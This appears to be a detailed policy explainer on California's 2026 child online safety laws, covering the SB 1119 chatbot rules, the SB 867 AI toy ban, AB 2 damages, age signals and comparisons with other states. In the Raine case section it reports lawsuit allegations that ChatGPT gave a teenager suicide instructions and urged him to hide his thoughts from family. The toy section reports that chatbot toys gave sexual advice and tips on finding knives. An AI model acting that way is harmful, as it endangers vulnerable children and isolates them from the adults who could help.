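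2. He writes that he has been thinking about hurting himself. The company must have taken reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging this or discouraging him from telling an adult. Its crisis protocol must give him a clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline.
3. He writes that he intends to kill himself that night. If the company determines that the threat is credible and imminent, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to his, as soon as practicable, and tell him that it is doing so. Or it can give him a quick, direct connection to 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent.
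4. If the company notified a parent, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and it can't delete his account while it holds them. The same applies if it learns that he died or seriously harmed himself because of the conversations. In that case it must also notify a parent if it hasn't already, where practicable.
5. If the company broke these rules and he came to harm as a result, his family could sue. A public prosecutor could seek a penalty whether or not he came to harm.

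The third step doesn't require a company to alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it does. A company can satisfy the rule with the crisis line alone, and the parental alert isn't available if no parent has linked an account. A company that does choose to alert a parent must hold back if the alert risks serious harm to the child.

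The words "if the operator determines" also leave room for evasion. The 17 August draft applied whenever a company knew "or should know" that a child was having such conversations. Under the final wording, a company that looks less carefully will find fewer cases that require it to act. But it would still need a documented protocol for reducing the risk of suicide content, and a protocol that never identified an imminent threat would be hard to defend in court.

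### Audits and the Attorney General

Finally, companies must have their chatbots independently audited. A chatbot already on the market needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, and one released later needs an audit before release. After that, the company must have an audit every two years and before any substantial change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The auditor checks whether the company has policies to meet each requirement, whether it has followed them, and what testing it has done on its safeguards.

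Companies with gross revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audit duty until 2032. That spares start-ups a large expense, but many companion apps probably come from companies below the threshold, so the duty may apply mainly to general-purpose chatbots for its first three years.

The company publishes a high-level summary of each audit and sends a fuller one to the Attorney General, who can demand the whole report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. SB 1119 has two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405. That appears to be the bill on a register of AI auditors that Newsom signed the day before. The version that applies without AB 1405 includes its own rules on auditors' independence and makes the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

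The final law gives the Attorney General fewer tasks than the June draft did. The draft would have had the office write audit regulations, publish yearly findings and give researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 1 July hearing. The final law has the office receive audit summaries, set up a public complaints system by 1 January 2028, and bring cases. From July 2027, companies must run their own public systems for reporting incidents.

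### Who can sue, and for how much

The Attorney General and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. One negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Under AB 1709, the maximum for the same number of children is $250 million.

Families can also sue under SB 1119, which makes it tougher in another respect. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can claim damages and legal fees and ask the court to order changes. They can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, usage reminders, default settings, AI notices and measures against the 14 listed behaviours. Only prosecutors can pursue breaches of the advertising, data or audit rules. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress".

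SB 243 is more generous because it lets an injured person claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a family doesn't have to prove the size of its loss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted that this right had drawn attention because of the large claims it might produce. SB 1119 moves the child-specific duties from that arrangement to one with no minimum payment. Families can still bring claims under other laws, including for wrongful death.

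### From SB 243 and AB 1064 to Adam's Law

SB 243 was the first American chatbot law with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Earlier drafts required outside audits and banned game-like rewards that encourage children to return, but legislators removed both provisions and some child safety groups withdrew their support, the technology site Built In reported. SB 1119 restores the audit requirement but does not ban the rewards by name.

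| | SB 243, as signed in 2025 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| When the child protections apply | When the company knows the user is a minor | After an age check, or to everyone |
| Time | A break reminder every three hours | One hour at a stretch and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it |
| Behaviour towards minors | Measures against sexually explicit material | Measures against 14 kinds of behaviour |
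| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for all users, with crisis referrals | Keeps that protocol and adds steps for imminent threats to children |
| Parents | No duty to offer controls | Linked accounts and adjustable settings |
| Outside audits | None | Every two years, for larger companies until 2032 |

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025), would instead have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Somebody can make almost any chatbot misbehave, so a company could rarely be sure that its product complied.

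Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he worried that its broad restrictions might unintentionally bar minors from using chatbots at all. Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful features and would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). SB 1119 mostly resolves this dispute in Newsom's favour. It covers many of the same harms, but compliance depends on the measures a company took, whereas under AB 1064 it would have depended on what the chatbot was capable of. SB 1119 is less strict than AB 1064, although it is longer.

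In his veto message, Newsom promised to work on a new bill in 2026. Less than 24 hours after the veto, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan attacked the timing in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), and her office accused the company of having lobbied against child safety legislation.

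### The Raine case

Adam Raine's mother, Maria, testified for the bill in April 2026. That month, Senator Steve Padilla's office issued a press release, *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, which presented allegations from the family's lawsuit against OpenAI as fact. The family's court filings allege that Adam repeatedly said he was going to kill himself, and that ChatGPT gave him instructions, encouraged him to hide his thoughts from his family and presented itself as the only one who could understand him. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

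Several clauses in SB 1119 closely match the allegations. Companies must try to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult. They must also preserve conversations, which would help families in the Raines' position find out what happened.

Adam was 16, however, and the law protects 16-year-olds less than younger children. It would have let OpenAI keep ChatGPT's memory on by default if the company had suitable safeguards. His parents could have turned the memory off through a linked account, but they would have had no guaranteed right to block the chatbot. They would have received an alert only if their account was linked to his and OpenAI chose to send one. The daily time limit and the measures against encouraging suicide would have applied to him in full.

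### Why OpenAI supported it, and what the last amendments removed

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their competing ballot initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. Other child safety and civil society groups objected that the ordinary legislative process was a better route, and the two partners halted the campaign. SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, then built on the initiative's framework. Senator Steve Padilla had AB 2023 set aside on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026), and SB 1119 went forward alone.

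Ann O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, explained in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* why the company supported the bill. She argued that California could set a strong standard while Congress failed to act, and that the bill rightly treated AI differently from social media. She added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure doesn't show how many of them also use it for company or comfort, the use that worried legislators.

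OpenAI also had more practical reasons to accept SB 1119. On 18 August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls, break reminders and stronger protections on self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI's published rules for users under 18 already prohibited romance, encouragement of emotional dependence and claims to be human. Much of SB 1119 would therefore require OpenAI's competitors to do what OpenAI says it already does. After AB 1064, the company also had reason to prefer a law it could accept.

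OpenAI's support was part of a wider change in its approach to state AI laws. Forlini reported that the company opposed such laws in 2025 and spoke favorably of a federal moratorium on them, but was negotiating over them by 2026. It endorsed four California bills at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks on SB 1119, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that they were "equally involved".

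Opposition came mostly from trade groups. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, calling its duties too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. Later drafts addressed some of these complaints. Legislators deleted the overlapping parts of SB 243 on 17 August, and the final law postpones audits for smaller companies.

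Parent Collective, Oakland Privacy and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego would support the bill only if legislators made it stronger. Overall, the last draft was weaker than the one before it.

| 17 August draft | Final law, after the 28 August amendments |
|---|---|
| A general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to minors | No general duty |
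| Alert a linked parent within 12 hours of conversations about suicide or self-harm | Alert a linked parent "as soon as practicable" or connect the child to a crisis line, and only for a credible and imminent threat |
| Memory off by default for all under-18s, except as needed for safety | Memory allowed by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, with safeguards |
| Children cannot give the chatbot lasting custom instructions unless a parent allows it | No such restriction |
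| Prevent the chatbot from expressing emotional attachment to a child | Removed from the list |
| Families can seek punitive damages, which punish a company beyond the harm it did | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive damages |
| Auditors send their reports to the Attorney General | Companies send a summary, and the Attorney General can request the report for cause |

It isn't clear who asked for which change. Forlini's source described moments of "intense negotiation" but couldn't disclose which points were most contentious. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that Altman tried to speak to the governor in the week of the final amendments, which also narrowed when families can sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly.

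The change on memory is the only one that closely matches OpenAI's public arguments. O'Leary argued that a chatbot with memory can apply safeguards more consistently, recognise a troubling pattern and help with long school projects. In a letter to Newsom dated the day of the amendments, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" for teenagers aged 13 to 17. The text is more restrictive than that phrase suggests, because memory stays off for users under 16 until a parent turns it on, except for information needed for purposes such as safety and the user's preferences.

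The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Wicks said after the vote that the bill's authors had "held the line on the essential safeguards". That fairly describes the age checks, the locked settings and the families' right to sue, which all survived. It is less accurate given the loss of the general duty, which would have covered dangers that nobody had thought to list.

### The toy moratorium

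SB 867 bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot in California from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. The bill covered toys for children aged 12 or younger when Padilla introduced it in January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* (2026), and a later version covered everyone under 18.

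The ban also covers exchanging such toys, offering them to retailers and holding them for sale. Families can keep the ones they already own. The ban doesn't cover a doll with a few recorded phrases, because the doll doesn't adapt its replies or meet anyone's social needs, or an app on a tablet, because the app isn't a toy. According to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), the definition of a companion chatbot also excludes simple voice assistants. It is less clear whether the ban covers a talking robot sold as a gadget for adults.

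SB 867 uses the remedies in SB 243. An injured person can sue to stop the violation and recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 867 adds no fine, so a shop that sold a banned toy might face little penalty under this law if the toy hurt nobody.

Senator Steve Padilla argued for the ban by saying that testers got some toys to give explicit sexual advice and tips on finding knives and matches around the house, according to his statement in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He also cited Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming what he described as a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot, and argued that the same technology was now going into toys. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Padilla's office, gave the example of teddy bears that run on the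 technology behind chatbots such as Grok.

Such examples prove that some toys reached the market without adequate safeguards, but they don't show how often a toy fails in ordinary play or whether better-built toys would fail too. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, makes roughly that objection, calling the bill overly broad and arguing that it would deny children potentially beneficial technology and discourage investment. The California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California also opposed the bill. The advocacy group Children Now sponsored it, and the consumer group CALPIRG supported it, according to the California Legislature's *SB 867 (Padilla)*.

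A temporary ban is easier to defend for toys than for chatbots in general. SB 1119 depends on age signals, notices that a child can understand and time limits that a parent can set, which suit a teenager with a phone much better than a four-year-old with a talking toy. Waiting would also do less harm, because few children need a talking toy for homework.

Padilla's office calls the moratorium on sales the first in the nation. That claim comes from the bill's own author, but if it is right, there is a clearer case for calling SB 867 the strictest law of its kind than there is for SB 1119. Unless legislators extend the ban, toys with companion chatbots can return to stores in 2031, and their makers will then have to follow Adam's Law.

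## What do the rest of the 13 laws require?

AB 2 increases what a large social media company must pay when its carelessness injures a child. It does not create a new duty, because California's Civil Code already makes everyone, companies included, responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care", or negligence. A family that wins such a case normally recovers its actual losses. From 1 January 2027, the signed text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2* (2026) will require a covered company to pay either $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages, whichever is larger. Four imaginary cases show how this works.

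| Child's actual damages | Violations proved | $5,000 per violation, capped | Three times actual damages | The company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $100,000 | 400 | $1 million | $300,000 | $1 million |
| $2 million | 10 | $50,000 | $6 million | $6 million |

The cap applies only to the first sum, so a badly injured child could win more than the $1 million maximum penalty reported in the press.

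A family would need 200 violations to reach the cap, and AB 2 doesn't define a violation. The family's lawyer might count every day on which a careless design reached the child. The company would answer that one careless design is one violation, worth $5,000. According to *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a June hearing, a New Mexico jury penalized Meta per violation in March 2026 under that state's law on unfair business practices. At $5,000 per violation, the total was $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations.

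### What a family has to prove

Under AB 2, the family must show that the company failed to use ordinary care and that this failure injured the child. The family doesn't have to show that the company knew the child's age, which opponents argued would push platforms to check every user's age. The hardest part will often be proving that an app caused the injury, because a depressed 15-year-old may also have troubles at school or at home. AB 2 doesn't make that easier to prove.

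The family's claim must also concern the company's own conduct, because a federal statute, Section 230, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a crash at 113 miles an hour while using it. The parents alleged a fault in the product's design, not in anyone's post. A Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, relied on that ruling when she let negligence claims proceed in a group of hundreds of lawsuits against social media companies. AB 2 does not change this distinction. A family could probably sue over a feed designed to keep a child scrolling all night, but not over one stranger's post about dieting.

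The law covers services where users create profiles, connect with each other and post, if the service has gross revenue above $100 million a year. A service that offers only email or private messaging isn't covered, and a chatbot that people use alone wouldn't be either.

AB 2 gives public authorities no separate power to collect these sums, although its official title refers to "civil penalties". Josh Lowenthal, who wrote it, proposed a similar bill in 2024. Legislators amended that bill so that only public prosecutors could seek the larger damages, and it died on the Senate floor. The 2026 law has no such limit, and according to the committee's analysis, the remedy belongs to the person who was harmed as a minor.

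Tripling damages for carelessness departs from ordinary negligence law, in which a plaintiff usually has to prove something worse, such as malice or fraud, to win more than the actual loss. The minimum of $5,000 per violation also makes smaller injuries worth a lawsuit, though the effect is weaker because AB 2 doesn't make a losing company pay the family's lawyers.

AB 2 won't help families who have already sued, because it excludes any case pending on or before 1 January 2027, including the existing Los Angeles lawsuits. In the first of those lawsuits to reach a verdict, a jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million. If the whole award had been for actual damages, AB 2 would have raised it to $18 million. The law expires on 1 January 2035.

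### Does the Meta settlement go further?

Meta had a more immediate reason to change its products. In August 2026 it settled the states' 2023 lawsuit as the trial began. ABC News reported a total of up to $18 billion and CalMatters up to $17 billion, so the final amount could be lower than either. ABC News counted the 29 states behind the 2023 lawsuit. A figure of 47 states also circulated, but it would have to include states outside that group.

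Some of the money will go towards addressing mental health harms to children, and the states will decide how to spend the rest. Even $17 billion is about a fifth of Meta's reported 2025 income of $83 billion.

| | Settlement | California law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Meta | Every covered company |
| "Likes" | Limited on minors' accounts | SB 976 has a rule, but a court has blocked it |
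| Notifications in school hours | Stopped for minors | SB 976 has a rule, but a court has blocked it |
| Personalised feeds and autoplay | No ban reported | Banned for under-16s by AB 1709 |
| Money | Up to $17 billion or $18 billion, already agreed | Penalties or damages, if the state or a family wins in court |

The settlement restricts Meta more tightly than state law does on likes and notifications. Courts have blocked SB 976's limits on notifications and its rule that companies hide "like" counts from minors by default, according to a tracker by the law firm Orrick. Meta has now promised the states something close to those blocked rules. A company that has agreed to a restriction is also poorly placed to ask a judge to strike it down as a violation of free speech.

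AB 1709 goes further than the settlement on feeds, if it survives in court. Meta objected to losing personalised content for teenagers, which it would have had little reason to do if it had already agreed to that in the settlement.

### How a phone passes on a child's age

AB 1709 and Adam's Law both depend on companies knowing how old a user is. The Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043 of 2025, is meant to provide this information through the user's device. Senators removed the bill's provisions on parental controls, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025). AB 1856, the age assurance law among the 13, revises the Act before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

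Suppose that a mother in Sacramento sets up a new phone for her 14-year-old daughter in February 2027. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the age signal travels as follows:

1. During set-up, the operating system asks the mother for her daughter's birth date or age. She doesn't have to prove it.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The daughter falls into the second.
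3. The daughter downloads a video app and opens it. The app's developer must now request the signal, either from the operating system or from the app store, which gets it from the operating system.
4. The developer receives the bracket, without her name or birth date. From then on the law treats the developer as knowing her age range, even if it ignores the signal.
5. The developer must use the signal to comply with other laws. Under AB 1709, for instance, it can't give her an addictive feed.

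The fourth step matters most for enforcement because a company that has received the signal can no longer claim it didn't know a user was a minor.

The law takes effect later and requires less for phones that families already own. The operating system's maker has until 1 July 2027 to offer a way to enter the main user's age on these phones. It only has to let the parent enter the age, whereas on a new phone it must require an answer. Developers have until the same date to request signals for many apps that users have already downloaded. Many children's phones may therefore send no signal when AB 1709 begins on 1 January, and social media companies would then need the fallback age check under SB 976.

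### Shared devices, websites and false birth dates

The signal describes a device's main user, even when someone else is using it. If a 10-year-old borrows her father's tablet, apps will receive the signal for an adult, and the Act imposes no liability for that.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), streaming services raised the related problem that several people often share one family account. Under the final text, a service that has clear information about a particular user's age must follow that information instead of the signal. If a father sets up a profile for his 10-year-old and enters her age, the service must treat her as a child even on his tablet.

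Websites are only partly covered. A developer that has received a signal through its app must apply that information when the same person logs in to its website from the same phone. The text is less clear about logins from another device. Someone who uses only the website sends no signal. An earlier version of AB 1856 would have covered browsers and websites directly, but legislators dropped that provision. They also exempted operating systems that anyone may copy, change and redistribute, such as most versions of Linux.

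The Act is weakest against a false birth date. A parent, or a teenager who sets up a phone alone, can enter one without penalty. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply aren't liable for a wrong signal, but a developer must not wilfully ignore "clear and convincing" information of its own that the signal is wrong. A birth date that a parent gave for a child's profile would qualify. It's uncertain whether a guess based on a user's friends and viewing habits would qualify, and companies have good reason to argue that it wouldn't. The Act also bars companies from prompting users to change their ages, which at least stops an app from inviting a 15-year-old to claim to be 18.

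Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, well below the amounts in AB 1709.

### The privacy objection

In May 2026 EFF argued that the age-bracket system endangers speech, privacy and security, and that AB 1856 would make matters worse because the draft still covered browsers and websites. After legislators amended the bill on 1 July, EFF formally withdrew its opposition in a letter to the Senate, *A.B. 1856* (2026). It may still object to the 2025 Act that the bill revises.

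The reply is that other age checks reveal far more. When a website inspects identity documents, thieves can steal whatever it keeps. The law firm Kelley Drye's guide to the Act, *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, described the Act as part of a move away from checks by individual sites and cited a data breach at Discord, a chat service, as an example of their risks. The Act limits the signal to the minimum information needed and forbids companies from passing it to third parties for other purposes.

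It is a good reply about identity documents, but every developer covered by the Act still has to request the signal, even the maker of a calculator app that has no use for it. A dishonest developer could therefore learn which phones belong to children under 13 by publishing an app and following the law.

### The design code, rewritten

AB 2246 replaces the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to Orrick's tracker, so it is very likely one of the 13. It applies to social media, games, shopping sites and any other online service that a significant number of children routinely use, but only if the company counts as a business under California's general consumer privacy law.

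The 2022 law was in litigation for most of its existence. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted part of an order that had blocked it, and many of its rules took effect on 3 April, according to a law firm's alert, *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). The new version copies portions of the old one and removes what federal courts had found unconstitutional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026).

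Much of the rest concerns data. According to the text published by CalMatters, companies must give children highly private default settings and explain their terms in language a child can follow. If a parent or anyone else can monitor a child or track the child's location, companies must show the child an obvious sign when this is happening. Companies may not collect data that the service doesn't need, build profiles of children by default except in narrow circumstances, or use manipulative designs to get children to give up their privacy. They must either estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

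Besides dropping the impact assessments, AB 2246 changes the 2022 law in two main ways to address the courts' objections. The 2022 law required platforms to consider the "best interest" of child users, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom. AB 2246 instead requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent four kinds of harm, ranging from physical harm to unlawful discrimination. These are nearly the same as the "covered harms" in Adam's Law.

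It also states that companies don't have to monitor or remove users' posts, restrict lawful speech, or keep children away from any piece of media. These limits make it harder to challenge as censorship, but they also give companies a defence whenever the harm came from what a child saw.

Adam's Law lost its general duty to prevent such harms, but AB 2246 imposes a similar duty on online services generally. AB 2246 doesn't exempt chatbots, so a prosecutor could probably use it against a company whose chatbot injured a child in a way that the 14 behaviours listed in Adam's Law don't cover. Both laws carry the same maximum penalties.

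AB 2246 is also tougher than the old code in some ways. It removes exceptions that had let companies keep or share unnecessary data about children. It allows a child to cancel any part of a contract, including the terms of service, that the child or a parent entered into because of a design feature. Families can't sue under AB 2246 itself, but this clause could help them in other lawsuits. For example, many companies' terms require private arbitration of disputes, and a child suing for negligence and seeking AB 2's higher damages might first try to cancel that term.

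At least one cross-reference in the laws now points to the wrong provision. AB 2246 requires companies to estimate ages under a particular subdivision of the Digital Age Assurance Act, but AB 1856, signed the same day, rearranged that section, and the subdivision cited is now a rule about operating systems sharing data. A court would probably read the reference as the legislature meant it.

### Child sexual abuse material

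AB 1946 strengthens an existing law that requires social media platforms to let users report child sexual abuse material and then to remove it. The reporting system was previously open only to people who appeared in the material, but any user in California can now use it, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1946* (2026), which reproduces the signed text.

The definition of abuse material is also wider. The old one covered obscene material in which a minor engaged in or simulated sexual conduct. The new one adopts federal definitions and adds intimate images of an identifiable minor, including realistic ones made with AI or other software. If a student uses an app to turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate into a realistic nude image, the platform must treat the result as abuse material, even though it shows no sexual act.

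After a report, the platform has to work to a timetable:

| Time after the report | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | Permanently block the material, if there is a reasonable basis to believe that it is abuse material |
| 72 hours | Confirm in writing what it has done |
| 7 days | Send the user a final decision |

Circumstances beyond a platform's control can extend these limits to 10 days. Platforms commonly identify known abuse images by comparing their digital fingerprints, called hashes, with a database. A newly made AI image won't be in that database, so AB 1946 requires a person to review any reported material that has no match and that the platform hasn't already blocked. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and block other copies. End-to-end encrypted messages, which the platform can't read, are exempt, and so are services run by nonprofit organisations.

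Public prosecutors can seek up to $250,000 for each day a company fails to meet the main duties. The person depicted can sue for actual damages, legal fees and up to $250,000 more per violation. The per-violation maximum falls to $125,000 if the platform blocked the material before the lawsuit, and can fall to $75,000 for companies that take part in a national programme for removing such images. Only AB 2 clearly exposes companies to a larger sum over a single child.

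AB 1946 also changes the rules against platforms knowingly assisting commercial sexual exploitation. The old law treated a platform as knowing about it once users had reported material for four consecutive months. The new law drops the four-month condition. Platforms can still protect themselves through regular audits, but they must now send the audits to the Attorney General as well as to their own directors.

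### The other six laws

Together with AB 1709, Adam's Law and the toy moratorium, these four account for seven of the 13. The governor's office said only that the other six cover school-issued devices, student data and digital wellness. The seven known laws have chapter numbers between 180 and 190, so 181, 182, 186 and 188 probably belong to four of the other six. Judging by their subjects, the six mostly concern schools, and nobody who called California's rules the strictest relied on them.

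## Do other states restrict social media for minors more tightly?

Some do. Minnesota's new law removes more features from under-16s' accounts than AB 1709 does and requires a parent's consent before a child can have an account. Florida bars under-14s from having accounts on platforms with addictive features. But California is stricter than most states in not letting parents lift the ban on addictive features for a child under 16.

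By July 2026, 21 states had passed laws on minors' use of social media, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's survey, *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026). The legal blog Inside Privacy's post *State and federal developments in minors privacy in 2026* (2026) listed eight states that had enacted new ones by the summer: South Carolina, Indiana, Idaho, Mississippi, New York, Minnesota, Louisiana and Illinois. Some of these laws ban addictive features for teenagers, while others allow the features if the user or a parent consents.

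In October 2025, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called Nebraska's social media law one of the strictest because it requires a parent's approval before anyone under 18 can open an account.

MultiState describes two strategies in these laws, restricting who can use a platform and dictating how companies design it. Florida restricts access, California regulates design, and Minnesota does both. There is no common scale for comparing limits on access with limits on design, so any ranking depends on which matters more.

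### The same two children in each state

The table shows what each state's law would let a 13-year-old and a 15-year-old have on a large short-video app once the law is in force. A "plain" account has no personalised feed or autoplay, and a "full" account is the one an adult gets. The court status comes mainly from Mayer Brown and from another law firm's survey, Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), with later rulings added.

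| Law | 13-year-old | 15-year-old whose parents agree to everything | 15-year-old whose parents refuse everything | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1709 | Plain account | Plain account | Plain account | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Minnesota, HF 4138 | Plain account if a parent agrees, otherwise none | Plain account | No account | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| Florida, HB 3 | No account | Full account | No account | In force |
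| Tennessee, HB 1891, and Mississippi, HB 1126 | Full account if a parent agrees, otherwise none | Full account | No account | In force during appeals |
| Ohio, HB 33, and Georgia, SB 351 | Full account if a parent agrees, otherwise none | Full account | No account | Appeals courts ruled for both states in 2026 |
| Nebraska, LB 383 | Full account if a parent agrees, otherwise none | Full account | No account | Partly blocked |
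| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feed only if a parent agrees | Full account | Account without a personalised feed | Starts 25 January 2027 |
| Virginia, SB 854 | One hour a day unless a parent agrees to more | As much time as her parents allow | One hour a day | Blocked |
| Texas, app store law | Can download the app only if a parent agrees | Full account | Can't download the app | In force |

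The ranking depends on what the parents allow. If the 15-year-old's parents agree to everything, California and Minnesota are the strictest states in the table, because she can have the adult version of the app in all the others. If her parents refuse everything, California is one of the most permissive, because she can still have a plain account there if the company offers one.

A parental consent rule may also effectively ban social media for children whose parents never made a decision about it. Tech Policy Press' tracker of these laws, *The state by state push to restrict youth access to social media*, reported critics' warnings about LGBTQ+ teenagers without their parents' support, homeless young people, and families who can't produce the right documents. AB 1709 avoids this problem because it requires nothing from parents.

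Which state is strictest also depends on the minor's age. For 13-year-olds, Florida is the strictest state in the table. For 17-year-olds, Tennessee and Mississippi are stricter than California because they require a parent's consent for any account, whereas SB 976 requires it only for an addictive feed. Neither AB 1709 nor Minnesota's law restricts what a 17-year-old sees.

### Minnesota, the closest rival

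Minnesota Governor Tim Walz signed HF 4138 on 26 May 2026 (Griffith, 2026, *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for Minnesota children*). Newsom signed AB 1709 more than three months later. Minnesota's restrictions start on 1 July 2027 (Minnesota Legislature, *Restrictions on social media to safeguard underage users*).

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 111--H.F.No. 4138* covers social media platforms with at least 10,000 account holders in the state, or with worldwide revenue of at least $1 billion in any of the past three years. It exempts streaming services and online games whose content doesn't come from users, while it is arguable whether AB 1709 does.

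| Test | California, AB 1709 | Minnesota, HF 4138 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | Under 16 | Under 16 |
| Accounts | Allowed without a parent's consent | Only with a parent's consent |
| Banned features | Personalised feeds and autoplay | Personalised feeds, autoplay, endless scrolling, most push notifications, counts of likes and shares, and badges or awards for use |
| Can a parent lift the feature ban? | No | No |
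| Age checks | A signal from the phone before the platform provides the feature, or the SB 976 check | A birth date at sign-up, then an estimate after 25 hours of use |
| Money | Up to $25,000 per child for negligence and $50,000 for a knowing violation | Damages for families, with a minimum of $10,000 if the violation was reckless or knowing |
| Who can go to court | Public prosecutors | Families and the state's attorney general |
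| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

Minnesota's law bans endless scrolling and most push notifications, both of which AB 1709 allows. Its definition of endless scrolling covers any content that keeps loading as the user moves down the page, so a platform would have to divide even a chronological feed into separate pages. A 15-year-old in Minneapolis would have to open each new page herself. She also wouldn't see how many people had liked her videos, and the platform couldn't use her personal information to choose which ads to show her.

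The two laws treat personalised feeds in much the same way. Both allow posts from accounts the user follows, as long as the platform doesn't rank them by other personal information. Minnesota's law may be slightly looser within a single visit. Its definition of personal information excludes searches, requests and selections that the user makes "during the current session", so a platform could argue that it may recommend videos based on the ones the user chose a few minutes earlier.

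Minnesota is clearly looser on age checks:

1. A new user gives her month and year of birth. If the date makes her under 16, the platform needs a parent's consent before it creates the account.
2. Once she has used the platform for 25 hours within six months, it has 14 days to estimate her age. It must treat her as a child unless it is at least 80% confident that she is 16 or older.
3. After 50 hours within six months, it has another 14 days to revise the estimate, and the threshold rises to 90%.
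4. It updates the estimate at least every six months that she remains on the platform.
5. If it concludes that she is a child and no parent has consented, it gives her 30 days to dispute this or get consent. Otherwise it must close the account.

The platform makes these estimates from information it collects in its ordinary business and doesn't have to ask for more. That protects adults' privacy, but a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date can use the full version for 25 hours and then up to two more weeks. The thresholds also allow for mistakes. If a platform had exactly 90% confidence that each of 10,000 users was at least 16, and its scores were accurate, about 1,000 of them would be under 16.

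A 40-year-old who reveals little about herself might not reach the threshold, and the platform would then have to treat her as a child until she disputed the result. Platforms do not have to estimate the age of anyone who has held an account continuously for seven years. Few children will qualify for this exemption, since a 15-year-old would have needed to open the account by the age of eight.

California's maximum penalties are higher than Minnesota's minimum damages. A knowing violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million in California. If the families of 10,000 Minnesota children sued over a knowing violation and won the minimum, the company would owe $100 million, plus any legal fees the court awarded. Larger actual losses would raise the total, and a court could add punitive damages for a consistent pattern of reckless or knowing conduct. A company that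 made reasonable efforts to comply isn't liable.

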